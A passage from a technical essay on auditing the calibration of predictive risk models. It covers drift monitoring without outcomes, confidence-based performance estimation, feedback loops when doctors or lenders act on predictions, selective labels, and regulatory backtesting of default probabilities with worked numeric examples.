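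It can also raise alarms over harmless changes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that a shift in predictions doesn't by itself show that performance has worsened. If more young people apply for loans, the inputs will change, but the advisor may still predict their defaults well. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) trained a simple model on loans that the American company Lending Club made in 2008, then monitored 1.37 million loans up to 2018. The input alarm, set at 0.25, went off every year from 2009, and three others that tracked the model's scores and confidence went off every year from 2012. A real lender would have retrained the model during those ten years, but an alarm that goes off every year still doesn't show whether or when the model became unreliable.

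The auditor can also run a second advisor on the same cases. If the two advisors' risk estimates for a case are 0.1% and 0.5%, at least one must be wrong by a factor of 2.2 or more. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes methods that estimate accuracy from how often models agree. But agreement is weak evidence if the models were trained on the same data, because both may fail to account for the same change. Other checks are to test whether one advisor's answers are consistent with each other and to count near misses. Counting near misses is most useful for tail risks such as market crashes.

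### Estimating performance from the advisor's own confidence

*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) describes confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), which goes further than an alarm by estimating performance. If the advisor is calibrated, a borrower with a stated default risk of 10% has a 90% chance of repaying, so a decision to lend has a 90% chance of being right. If a lender approves three loans with stated risks of 10%, 10% and 20% and refuses a fourth with a risk of 60%, the expected number of correct decisions is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 3.2 out of four, so the estimated accuracy is 80%.

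Using this method to audit calibration is circular. It estimates the number of defaults by adding up the stated probabilities, which is also how the auditor calculates the expected number in the observed-to-expected ratio. The estimated ratio is therefore always 1. For 10,000 borrowers with a stated risk of 0.1%, the method predicts 10 defaults whether 16 or 160 of them will default. Understating the risk also raises the estimated accuracy. If the lender approves all of these borrowers, the estimate is 99.9%, but it would have been 99.99% if the advisor had stated a risk of 0.01%.

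Kivimäki and colleagues say their guarantees depend on calibration, and in their tests, poor calibration led to a large overestimate of accuracy. They trained models on eight public datasets and estimated performance in batches of 500 cases. On data from an online tutoring system, the model was 94.2% accurate on cases like those in its training data, and the estimate was almost exactly right. On cases from a different population, accuracy fell to 58.6%, but the estimate was still about 90%. The model's calibration error on those cases was 32 percentage points, almost the same as the error in the estimate.

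The estimates were much better on most of the other datasets, where calibration remained good, but they were still imprecise for rare events. On unemployment data with an event rate of 5.2%, the error in the estimated hit rate varied by about 15 percentage points either way, because a batch of 500 contains only about 26 events.

A shift in inputs can break the method even if the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) simulated data in which only the share of hard cases rose. A flexible model's accuracy fell to 87%, and the estimate was off by about 1 percentage point. The accuracy of a logistic regression, which was too simple for the curved pattern in the data, fell to 52%, but its estimated accuracy stayed near 80%. The regression's probabilities had been right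 on average for the old mix of cases but were badly wrong for the new one.

Once an audit with real outcomes has confirmed the calibration, CBPE can estimate how many mistakes to expect on a new mix of borrowers, as long as the calibration holds for them. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) notes that a score fitted to one period's outcomes may not stay calibrated after the cases change.

### Changes that leave no trace

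Solozobov tested how much an auditor can detect without outcomes, using 590,540 online card payments over 182 days, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. A model trained on the first 30 days scored the payments in the next five 30-day periods. Three kinds of check ran alongside it, looking for shifts in the inputs, in the scores and in the model's uncertainty. Solozobov then altered the data in three ways:

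| Change to the data | Periods in which the checks detected it |
|---|---|
| Random noise in 3 of the 52 inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in the inputs, and altered fraud labels | 5 of 5 |
| Fraudulent payments relabeled as legitimate, inputs untouched | 0 of 5 |

The perfect results in the first two rows don't show how small a shift the checks can find, because the noise pushed the PSI of the inputs to at least 12.9, more than 50 times the alarm threshold of 0.25. In the second row, the checks detected only the noise.

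In the third row, the relabeling cut the fraud rate in the last period from 3.4% to 0.2%. The model's stated probabilities didn't change, so its observed-to-expected ratio fell roughly 17-fold. Every check gave the same reading as on the unaltered data. When Solozobov repeated the test on the Lending Club loans, switching the outcomes of up to 25% of them, all four monitors again gave the same readings as on the unaltered data in all ten years.

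The experiment also covered blind periods of 30 to 180 days, but it simulated them with a formula instead of using real reporting delays. The formula reduces the value of old evidence by about 2% a day, so Solozobov's overall score for the evidence falls below its required minimum after about a month even if nothing changes. That timing results from the chosen rate and isn't a finding about fraud.

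The failure in the third row was certain before the experiment began. Suppose two lenders receive identical applications from 10,000 borrowers. The true risk of default is 0.1% at the first lender, but a change in bankruptcy law has raised it to 1% at the second. The advisor gives both sets of borrowers the same probabilities because it sees the same applications. Any check that uses only the applications and the probabilities must give the same result for both lenders. If it raises a false alarm at the first lender 5% of the time, it will catch the tenfold error at the second only 5% of the time.

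Neither a better tool nor more data without outcomes can solve this. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that additional cases without outcomes describe the inputs more precisely but can't reveal how outcomes depend on them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that estimating a model's accuracy on new data without outcomes requires an assumption about how the data changed. Changes in how outcomes depend on inputs often affect the inputs too. For example, a recession that makes borrowers riskier also lowers the incomes on their applications, which may set off the input alarm. But the auditor can't infer from the size of the input change how wrong the probabilities are.

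With a strong enough assumption, an auditor can sometimes estimate miscalibration without new outcomes. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) does this when the event has become more or less common, but cases with the event and cases without it each look the same as before. Suppose past outcomes show that the advisor gives high scores to 60% of borrowers who default and 10% of those who repay. With a default rate of 2%, 11% of all borrowers would get high scores. If 12% now do and the assumption holds, the default rate has doubled to 4%, and an advisor calibrated to the old rate now understates the risk.

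The share of high scores rarely helps detect a change in the rate of a rare event. If the default rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the share of high scores rises only from 10.05% to 10.10%. In a sample of 10,000 borrowers, chance alone typically moves that share by 0.3 percentage points. A slight change in how often safe borrowers get high scores would also look like a large change in the default rate.

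The other way to get around the limit is to collect some outcomes early. Solozobov suggests checking real outcomes at intervals of less than 30 days, though that figure comes from the same formula. A bank can check for card fraud early by phoning a random sample of cardholders and asking whether they recognize a payment. This doesn't work for loan defaults, because a default in month 30 hasn't happened yet in month 3.

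| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Survival analysis of unfinished cases | Errors that affect the outcomes so far | Errors in risks that appear only late in the term |
| Early reports, scaled up | A change in the number of events, if reporting speed is stable | Whether there are more events or people report them sooner |
| Stand-in outcomes | Errors that also change how often the stand-in happens | A change in how often the stand-in leads to the real outcome |
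| Shifts in inputs and scores | Whether the advisor sees different cases | Whether its probabilities are right for either the old cases or the new ones |
| Disagreement between models | That at least one model is wrong | Which one is wrong, or an error that they share |
| Confidence-based performance estimation | The number of mistakes to expect, if the advisor is calibrated | Whether the advisor is calibrated |
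| Estimating a new base rate from the scores | How common the event has become, if it otherwise looks the same and isn't very rare | Any other change in the link between inputs and outcomes |
| Investigating a random sample early | Calibration for events that have already happened, such as fraud | Anything about events still to come |

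## When the advice changes the outcome

A rain forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, so a weather service can compare the forecast with what happens. Doctors and lenders act on predicted risks, and their actions change the outcome or prevent anyone from observing it. Waiting doesn't solve this problem, as it would if the outcome were only delayed. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain the difference using two terms from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Weather is a "level-one" system, which predictions don't affect. The oil market is "level-two", because a forecast that prices will rise next week can lead traders to buy at once and push the price up.

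### Treatment that works

Take an advisor that gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of a heart attack, which is correct if nobody treats them. Doctors treat 600 of them, and the treatment halves the risk:

| | Patients | Risk | Heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| Untreated | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 14% | 140 |

The stated risks add up to 200 heart attacks but only 140 occur, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.7 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.83). A standard audit would wrongly conclude that the advisor overstates the risk, and more data would only make that conclusion look more certain. An advisor that wrongly states 20% when the untreated risk is 28.6% can pass the same audit, because the same treatment brings the number of heart attacks down to about 200 and the ratio to 1.

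Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a related result for a simple setting in which doctors treated either everybody or nobody before they had the model. If the model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. An auditor who finds perfect calibration after deployment should therefore check whether anyone acts on the advice.

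Recalibrating the advisor on these outcomes would lower the stated risk to 14%. If doctors offer the treatment only above 15%, nobody gets it the next year and 200 patients have heart attacks, 60 more than before. Because the advisor predicted 140, the auditor then raises the stated risk back to 20%. Liley, Emerson and colleagues prove in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) that repeated updating can make the stated risk swing between two values, as it does here, or settle on one in between.

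Repeated recalibration can also do harm when the stated risk settles. Suppose the share of patients treated is always three times the stated risk, so 60% are treated at a stated risk of 20%. With repeated recalibration, the stated risk settles at 15.4%, with 46% of patients treated and 154 heart attacks. The advisor then passes every audit, but 14 more patients a year have heart attacks than under the original advice. Liley and colleagues compare this to influenza vaccination, which can make the disease look too rare to be worth vaccinating against.

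### Advice that makes itself true

Advice can also bring about the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that helps decide who gets ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their example, hospitals don't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After developers retrain the model on such deaths, it predicts 0% for similar patients. Even if ECMO improves enough to save these patients, nobody will find out, because they never receive it.

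A prediction of death can also come true because doctors withdraw life support in response to it. If an advisor gives 100 patients a 95% risk of death and doctors withdraw care from all of them, all 100 will probably die. With full care, about five could have lived if the true risk was 95%, and about 40 if it was 60%. The records are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the 95% was accurate. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, and argues that both kinds get in the way of learning. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. Those patients may be unusual, though, because their doctors may have noticed signs of recovery.

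Discrimination can improve while patients get worse. In an example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients with a low predicted chance of surviving six months. These are the patients with fast-growing tumors, which respond best to radiotherapy. With invented survival rates and two groups of equal size, the results might be:

| Tumor | Predicted survival | Survival when all had radiotherapy | Survival under the new rule |
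|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the groups are now further apart. A calibration check does find an error in the second row, but correcting the prediction to 20% only strengthens the case for withholding the treatment.

### Applicants with no repayment record

A lender can observe repayment only on loans it makes. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyzes a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications for consumer credit and saw 169 of those borrowers default. The default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7%, if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, to 61%, if all of them would have. Lenders often use statistical methods called reject inference to estimate the missing outcomes, but according to the paper, the bank's data can't determine the quantity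 that such estimates are meant to correct.

Approved loans are enough for some questions. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, give the exact condition. Among cases with the same stated risk,

average error in approved cases = average error in all cases + Cov(error, approval) / share approved

where the error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the stated risk, and Cov is the covariance. The last term is zero if the bank decides by the stated risk alone. It is also zero if the bank uses other information that the stated risk already fully reflects.

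A calibrated advisor can look miscalibrated when a loan officer knows more than it does and the auditor sees outcomes only for approved loans. Suppose the advisor gives each of 1,000 applicants a 10% risk of default, which is correct on average. The officer phones their employers and learns that half have secure jobs and a 5% risk, while the others have a 15% risk. If the officer approves only the first group, 25 of the 500 default when the advisor predicted 50, so the advisor appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who reject applicants over a court judgment for debt that isn't among the scoring model's inputs. If the bank records such reasons, the auditor can compare applicants who are alike in those respects.

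The bank also can't use approved loans to check risk estimates above its cut-off. If it refuses everyone with a stated risk over 10%, it has no outcomes to show whether a stated risk of 15% is right, and it needs to know that before it relaxes the cut-off.

These effects can be large. Somani and colleagues studied an advertising system at Microsoft, using relevance ratings that covered both rejected and accepted ads. The same model's average calibration error was 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points for all candidate ads but about 8 points for those that passed the filters. In a lending simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, testing a model only on accepted applicants implied a default rate of 1.4% among those it rated safest, when the true rate was about 21%. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) reports that 1,967 real loans a lender granted without scoring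 defaulted 1.7 times as often as the loans it had accepted in the usual way.

Kozodoi and colleagues estimate performance on all applicants by drawing the missing outcomes at random from prior probabilities, such as an existing model's scores. On real loans, this cut the typical error in the estimated Brier score from 0.031 to 0.007. But using the audited advisor's own probabilities as the prior would be circular, as with confidence-based performance estimation.

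Retraining on approved loans can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs a case in which every applicant would repay, but the model approves only the 10% with a certain characteristic. After retraining on these applicants' loans, which were all repaid, the model gives that characteristic as much weight as its settings allow and rates everyone else as even less likely to repay.

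An auditor who can't fill in the missing outcomes can still report a range. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) calculates ranges for a model's largest errors by limiting how far the odds of the event can differ between observed and hidden cases with the same recorded characteristics. The same limit works for default rates. Suppose a bank approves 40% of a group of similar applicants and 5% of those default. If the rejected applicants' odds of default would have been within a factor of two of the approved applicants' odds, the default rate for the whole group is between 3.5% and 7.7%. A larger sample with the same approval and default rates would not narrow that range, because the limit on the odds sets its width.

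Finding some of the hidden outcomes reduces the ambiguity. Mansouri hid known loan repayments and recovered about 16% of them. Recovering the ones that mattered most removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% for a random choice. A bank could also check how refused applicants repaid other lenders, as *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) does for mortgages. This assumes that people who repay a car loan would also have repaid the mortgage.

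### Correcting for past decisions

Before correcting anything, the auditor has to establish what the stated probability refers to. A 20% risk could mean the risk if nobody acts, the risk under usual care, or the risk once doctors have read the advice. Ideally, the advisor states a risk for each option. If it had stated 20% without treatment and 10% with it, the auditor would have expected 80 heart attacks among untreated patients and 60 among treated patients, for a total of 140, which matches the number that occurred.

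Comparing treated and untreated patients separately fails if doctors treat those who look sickest. Suppose the same 1,000 patients are a mix of frail and robust people, and the advisor gives all of them the correct average risk of 20%:

| | Patients | Risk without treatment | Untreated | Heart attacks among untreated | Weight | Weighted heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 500 | 30% | 50 | 15 | 10 | 150 |
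| Robust | 500 | 10% | 350 | 35 | 1.43 | 50 |

Only 50 of the 400 untreated patients (12.5%) have heart attacks, so the advisor again appears to overstate the risk. The auditor can correct this by weighting each untreated patient by 1 divided by that patient's chance of going untreated. The weighted total is 200 heart attacks in 1,000 patients, or 20%.

This method needs a record of whatever the doctors noticed, and some untreated patients of every kind. If doctors had treated all the frail patients, there would be no untreated frail patients to weight. Large weights also make the estimate less precise, and here the 400 untreated patients are only about as informative as 175 chosen at random. The more closely doctors follow the advice, the fewer exceptions there are to weight. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns against simply using patients who received a score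 but no treatment as a comparison group.

Differences between decision-makers can provide evidence even when their reasons are unknown. If a bank assigns applicants to loan officers at random, a strict officer might approve 500 of 1,000 applicants and see 15 defaults, while a lenient one approves 800 of 1,000 and sees 48. The extra 300 loans account for 33 defaults, a rate of 11% that the auditor can compare with the advisor's stated risks for those loans. This assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, and that officers affect repayment only by approving or refusing. The comparison provides no evidence about the 200 applicants in every 1,000 whom both would refuse. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this approach but describes the assumptions needed for an exact answer as overly strong. *Identification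 and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also covers decision-makers, such as judges, who know more than the record contains, but gives only bounds in that case.

### Monitoring when doctors respond to the advice

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, apply these ideas to continuous monitoring. Their example is a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond by scheduling a follow-up appointment, and the model states a risk with and without one. Feng and colleagues adapted the CUSUM chart to look for three kinds of failure:

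| Failure | Needed with ordinary records | Needed if the hospital randomizes appointments |
|---|---|---|
| The model's yes-or-no predictions are right too rarely | Doctors' reasons on record, both options used for every kind of patient, and a preliminary study of whom doctors treat | Both options used for every kind of patient |
| The same, within a chosen subgroup | The same | The same |
| Stated risks are too extreme in some subgroup | Doctors' reasons on record | No further assumption |

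In a simulation, risk rose suddenly after 500 patients. A chart that ignored the doctors' decisions was the fastest to detect the rise when it affected everyone, but one of the slowest in some other cases. Among the charts that allowed for those decisions, the one for extreme risks was consistently the most likely to detect the change.

Randomizing appointments sped up detection when the risk rose for patients with an appointment, the less common option, but slowed it when the risk rose for patients without one, because randomizing left fewer patients in that group. Feng and colleagues consider the chart for extreme risks, used with ordinary records, a reasonable choice for this model. But that chart can raise an alarm over a small subgroup for which the model was never calibrated, so the hospital may have to recalibrate the model before monitoring starts.

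Later work has looked at whether the advice affects outcomes at all. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, includes a method for distinguishing drift that a model caused from drift with other causes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before deployment and comparing the outcomes. If the event rates under the two predictions add up to *s* and differ by *d*, the number of cases needed for each prediction at the 5% level is

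*N* = 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²)

If the outcome rates with and without the advice are 20% and 10%, a test needs 98 cases per group to detect the difference about half the time. If the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, it needs about 11,500 per group. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases. An auditor of rare events will therefore often be unable to tell whether the advice changes outcomes.

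### Randomizing a small share of decisions

With random exceptions, auditors don't need to know why people decided as they did. A lender can approve a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse. A hospital can randomly choose a group of patients, called a hold-out set, whose doctors don't receive the advisor's estimates but can still offer every treatment. Auditors can use these patients' outcomes to test estimates of the risk under usual care, which differs from the risk without treatment.

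In lending, approving a few applicants who would otherwise be refused provides a lot of evidence because their stated risks are high. A lender that refuses 2,000 applicants a year with an average stated risk of 15% could approve 5% of them. It would expect 15 defaults among those 100 loans, which is usually enough to detect an actual risk twice the stated one. If a default costs $10,000 and a repaid loan earns $1,000, the loans would lose about $65,000 a year. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, randomizing 8% of decisions lowered the average score per decision by only about 0.5%, but the study didn't measure the effect on total cash collected.

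*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) suggests two ways to cut the cost. The lender can limit how far below its usual standard it lends, or it can offer a very small loan first. But someone who repays a small loan may still default on a large one. Exceptions near the threshold are also cheap under the cost–loss rule. If a $1,000 guarantee prevents a $100,000 loss, skipping it for a borrower with a 1.1% risk adds only $100 to the lender's costs on average. These exceptions also test the advisor where an error is most likely to change a decision.

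The ethical objection to randomizing is that it treats some people worse in order to learn from them. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) treat this objection as a serious one in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. Clinical trials usually rest on equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which option is better. If a risk score has already improved care, there is no such uncertainty, and doctors who lack the score can't give patients information those patients might reasonably expect. Asking for consent respects patients' choices, but volunteers may differ from other patients, which would bias the results.

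Chislett and colleagues reply that the alternatives also do harm. A score that nobody updates goes out of date, and one updated on treated patients can understate the risk for later patients. They suggest randomizing whole hospitals or regions so that each doctor can treat all patients alike, although this creates differences in care between places. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also favor randomizing by caregiver, because it shows whether access to the advice improves patients' health, which calibration can't show.

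The case for a hold-out set depends on what patients could lose. Chislett and colleagues think one is defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish score for the risk of emergency admission within a year, because doctors have time to notice problems in other ways. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its estimates every 15 minutes for hospital patients who may need life-saving treatment at once. In lending, the exception gives applicants the loan they asked for but can still hurt them. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) points out that an offer may lead borrowers to think they can afford to repay when they probably can't.

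Where withholding advice would be too dangerous, the auditor can use trials of the treatment. If trials show that the heart treatment cuts the risk by 30% to 60%, the 140 heart attacks imply an untreated risk of between 17% and 22%, which is consistent with the stated 20%. This assumes that the treated and untreated patients started with the same risk. If doctors chose the frailest patients for treatment, the true untreated risk is higher.

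## Auditing advice on credit defaults

Large banks already test their estimates of borrower default every year, so an auditor of an AI credit advisor can start from an established procedure. Each estimate is a probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower who isn't in default today will default within a fixed period, usually one year. Banks sort borrowers into rating grades and give everyone in a grade the same PD.

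The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) specify many details that an audit log also needs. The test of default probabilities covers customers who were not in default at the start of the year and uses the probabilities that applied on that day. A customer who defaults twice counts once. If the bank moves a customer to another model and the customer then defaults, the default still counts against the original model, so the bank can't improve a model's record by reassigning struggling borrowers. A payment that is late only because of a computer error doesn't count as a default.

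The ECB tests the final probability of default, after staff have overridden the model and added safety margins, so a poor advisor can pass. If the advisor gives 1%, the true risk is 1.4% and the bank raises the estimate to 1.5%, the final estimate will usually pass. An auditor of the advisor should also test the advisor's original estimate.

### A forecast for the coming year or an average over the cycle

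A PD of 1% may describe the coming year or an average year. Suppose a grade has 10,000 borrowers, and one year in three is a recession:

| Year | Defaults | Coming-year forecast | Cycle average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Ordinary | 50 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Recession | 200 | 2% | 1% |

Each column of PDs is correct for its purpose. But if the auditor tests the cycle average against each year's defaults, the average seems to be twice the actual risk in ordinary years and half of it in the recession. If the auditor compares an ordinary year's forecast of 0.5% with the long-run default rate of 1%, the forecast seems half as high as it should be.

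To price a one-year loan, a lender needs a forecast of the borrower's probability of default (PD) in the coming year. Capital rules use the long-run average PD, because the capital formula makes its own allowance for a bad year. European banks therefore report long-run average PDs to supervisors. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper from the European Banking Authority, compares these PDs with defaults on loans to small and medium-sized companies from 2017 to 2024. The average PD was between 1.2 and 1.9 times the default rate each year, which suggests that banks are cautious overall, but some banks' PDs were only about half their default rate.

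The log should record which kind of PD the advisor gives. If the advisor is a language model, the prompt has to specify which kind it wants, for instance by asking for "the probability of default within 12 months, given current economic conditions".

### The binomial and Jeffreys tests

The binomial test, which appears in the Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems*, sets a limit on a grade's default rate:

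limit = PD + 1.645 × √(PD × (1 − PD) / *N*)

Here *N* is the number of borrowers, and 1.645 gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. For 1,000 borrowers with a PD of 1%, the limit is 1.52%, or 15.2 defaults, so the grade passes with 15 defaults and fails with 16.

The ECB uses the Jeffreys test, which starts from a standard prior for an unknown proportion and updates it with the year's results. It then calculates the probability that the true default rate is below the stated PD:

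*p* = *F*(PD; *D* + ½, *N* − *D* + ½)

where *D* is the number of defaults and *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution with those two parameters. In the same grade, 16 defaults give a *p* of 3.6% and 15 give 6.3%, so at the 5% level the limit is the same as in the binomial test.

Supervisors mainly worry about understated risks, and these tests detect only those. An auditor can also use the Jeffreys formula to look for overstated risks, because a *p* close to 100% means the PD is probably too high. With only 4 defaults in this grade, *p* would be 98%.

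The binomial and Jeffreys tests nearly always agree, but a grade can fail one and pass the other. Casellina and colleagues describe a real grade with 9,493 borrowers, a PD of 1.54% and 166 defaults. The binomial limit is 165.9 defaults, so the grade failed by a single default. On the same rounded figures, the Jeffreys *p* is about 5.2%, a narrow pass. The grade held about €29 billion in loans, and its failure alone raised the share of loans in failing grades in 2023 from 13.5% to 17.2%.

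A pass or fail also doesn't show the size of the error. If the PD is 0.83% and the default rate is 0.92%, a grade with 3,000 borrowers passes and one with 50,000 fails, although the gap is the same. Casellina and colleagues therefore also calculated that if banks raised each failing PD just enough to pass, their combined capital ratio would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points from 15.7%. An auditor of an AI advisor can compare the error with the tolerance that the users agreed on in advance.

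The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of grades. The ECB asks for a test of every grade and another of the whole portfolio. With ten grades tested at the 5% level, a calibrated advisor has up to a 40% chance of failing at least one.

### Borrowers who share an economy

Both tests assume that borrowers default independently. The usual way to drop this assumption is the one-factor model, which also underlies the Basel capital rules. It gives each borrower a financial health for the year:

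health = √*ρ* × *S* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *ξ*

*S* is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and *ξ* is the borrower's own luck. Each follows a standard normal distribution. A borrower defaults if this health falls below Φ⁻¹(PD), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The asset correlation *ρ* sets how much the economy matters, and with *ρ* = 0 the defaults are independent. Once *S* is known, every borrower in the grade has the same risk:

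risk in that year = Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) − √*ρ* × *S*) / √(1 − *ρ*))

Here are the results for a PD of 1% and an asset correlation of 12%, the lowest value in the Basel formula for companies:

| Year | *S* | Default rate | Defaults per 1,000 borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-20 good year | 1.64 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Middling year | 0 | 0.66% | 7 |
| 1-in-20 bad year | −1.64 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 1-in-100 bad year | −2.33 | 5.3% | 53 |

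The 95% limit for 1,000 borrowers therefore rises from about 15 defaults to about 31. An auditor who keeps the limit at 15 will fail a perfectly calibrated grade about one year in five. Raising the limit to 31 solves that problem but reduces the chance of detecting a true PD of 2% in a single year from about 46% to about 19%, assuming the same correlation.

The model also implies that the true default risk is below its long-run average in about two years out of three. If the years are independent, there is a one-in-eight chance that it stays below average for five years in a row, so an advisor that understates the average can look accurate for a long time.

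More borrowers barely help. An asset correlation of 12% at this PD corresponds to a default correlation of about 1.2%, so a single year is never worth more than about 85 independent borrowers, however large the bank. The table shows the standard error of the observed default rate as an estimate of the 1% average, in percentage points:

| Borrowers | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
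| 1,000 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.09 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 100,000 | 1.08 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Multiplying the number of borrowers by 100 has almost no effect on the standard error of the estimated probability of default (PD), while going from one year of data to five cuts it by more than half. Even with five years, the minimum history that the Basel rules require, the standard error is still half the PD.

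Even that is optimistic, because bad years tend to cluster. Casellina and colleagues estimate a correlation of roughly 40% between default rates in consecutive years, though they caution that eight years of data are too few for a formal assessment. If that correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional year of separation, five years of data carry about as much information as 2.6 independent years.

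In their simulations with correlated defaults and a default probability of 0.5%, the false-alarm rate of the ordinary binomial test ranged from about 10% with 500 borrowers to 28% with 10,000. They then corrected the test for both kinds of correlation and applied it to 2,250 yearly results for rating grades at 45 banks. The share of loans in failing grades dropped from 16.7% to about 3%. This is only weak evidence that the other 97% have accurate default probabilities, because the corrected test misses most moderate errors. Repeated failures are more informative. Of the banks with failing grades in at least five of the eight years, almost 85% had a failing grade in the last year. A long recession could explain several failures in a row, but probably not failures that continue after other banks have recovered.

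The wider limit suits forecasts of the average default rate over an economic cycle. If the vendor claims that its advisor forecasts the coming year, the limit should be stricter, because such a forecast should partly anticipate the state of the economy. If the advisor predicted *S* exactly, defaults would be independent given *S*, and the limit would return to about 15 defaults for every 10 expected. No advisor predicts *S* that well, so a fair value of *ρ* lies between zero and the value used for cycle averages. The auditor and vendor should agree on this value beforehand, so that a vendor who advertises the advisor's ability to anticipate recessions can't later use a recession to excuse its failure.

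### Portfolios with almost no defaults

Some portfolios, such as loans to governments or other banks, can go for years without a default. If none of 100 borrowers defaults, the observed default rate is zero, but a lender can't assume that the risk is zero. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, suggest using an upper confidence bound as the probability of default (PD). If defaults are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − PD)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of 2.95%, close to the 3/100 given by the rule of three.

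With several grades, they assume only that the bank has ranked them correctly. The best grade can't be riskier than the others, so the most cautious assumption is that it is equally risky, and its bound can draw on every borrower in the portfolio. In their example, grades A, B and C have 100, 400 and 300 borrowers and no defaults. The bounds at 95% confidence are:

| Grade | Borrowers used | One year, independent | One year, asset correlation 12% | Five years, correlated |
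|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.37% | 1.31% | 0.16% |
| B | 700 | 0.43% | 1.45% | 0.18% |
| C | 300 | 0.99% | 2.78% | 0.37% |

Correlation between defaults roughly triples the bounds, because one good year may only reflect a strong economy. Four more years without a default lower the bounds by a factor of seven or eight.

A common objection is that these PDs are too cautious. Suppose two borrowers in grade B and one in grade C default, so the whole portfolio's default rate is 0.375%. If defaults are independent, grade A's 95% bound rises to 0.97%, although none of its own borrowers defaulted. Even at 50% confidence, all three grades get PDs above the portfolio's default rate. Pluto and Tasche suggest scaling the PDs down until their average matches either the default rate or an upper bound for the whole portfolio. Matching the default rate removes all the caution, and it doesn't work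 if there were no defaults.

Another objection is that the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of confidence level. For 100 borrowers without a default, it ranges widely:

| Confidence level | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the PD | 0.69% | 1.38% | 2.28% | 2.95% | 4.50% |

Nothing in the data favors one of these levels. Pluto and Tasche argue for moderate ones and suggest that supervisors might set a standard.

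They also doubt that the bounds add much to a test of existing PDs, which usually lie well below the bounds. One advisor could state a PD of 0.3% for these 100 borrowers and another 0.03%, and both would be consistent with the record. The bound is a prudent figure for the bank to plan with, but the auditor can't use it to determine which advisor is right.

A Bayesian estimate avoids the confidence level. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, starts from a uniform prior, which treats every PD from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *k* defaults among *n* independent borrowers, the average estimate is

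(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

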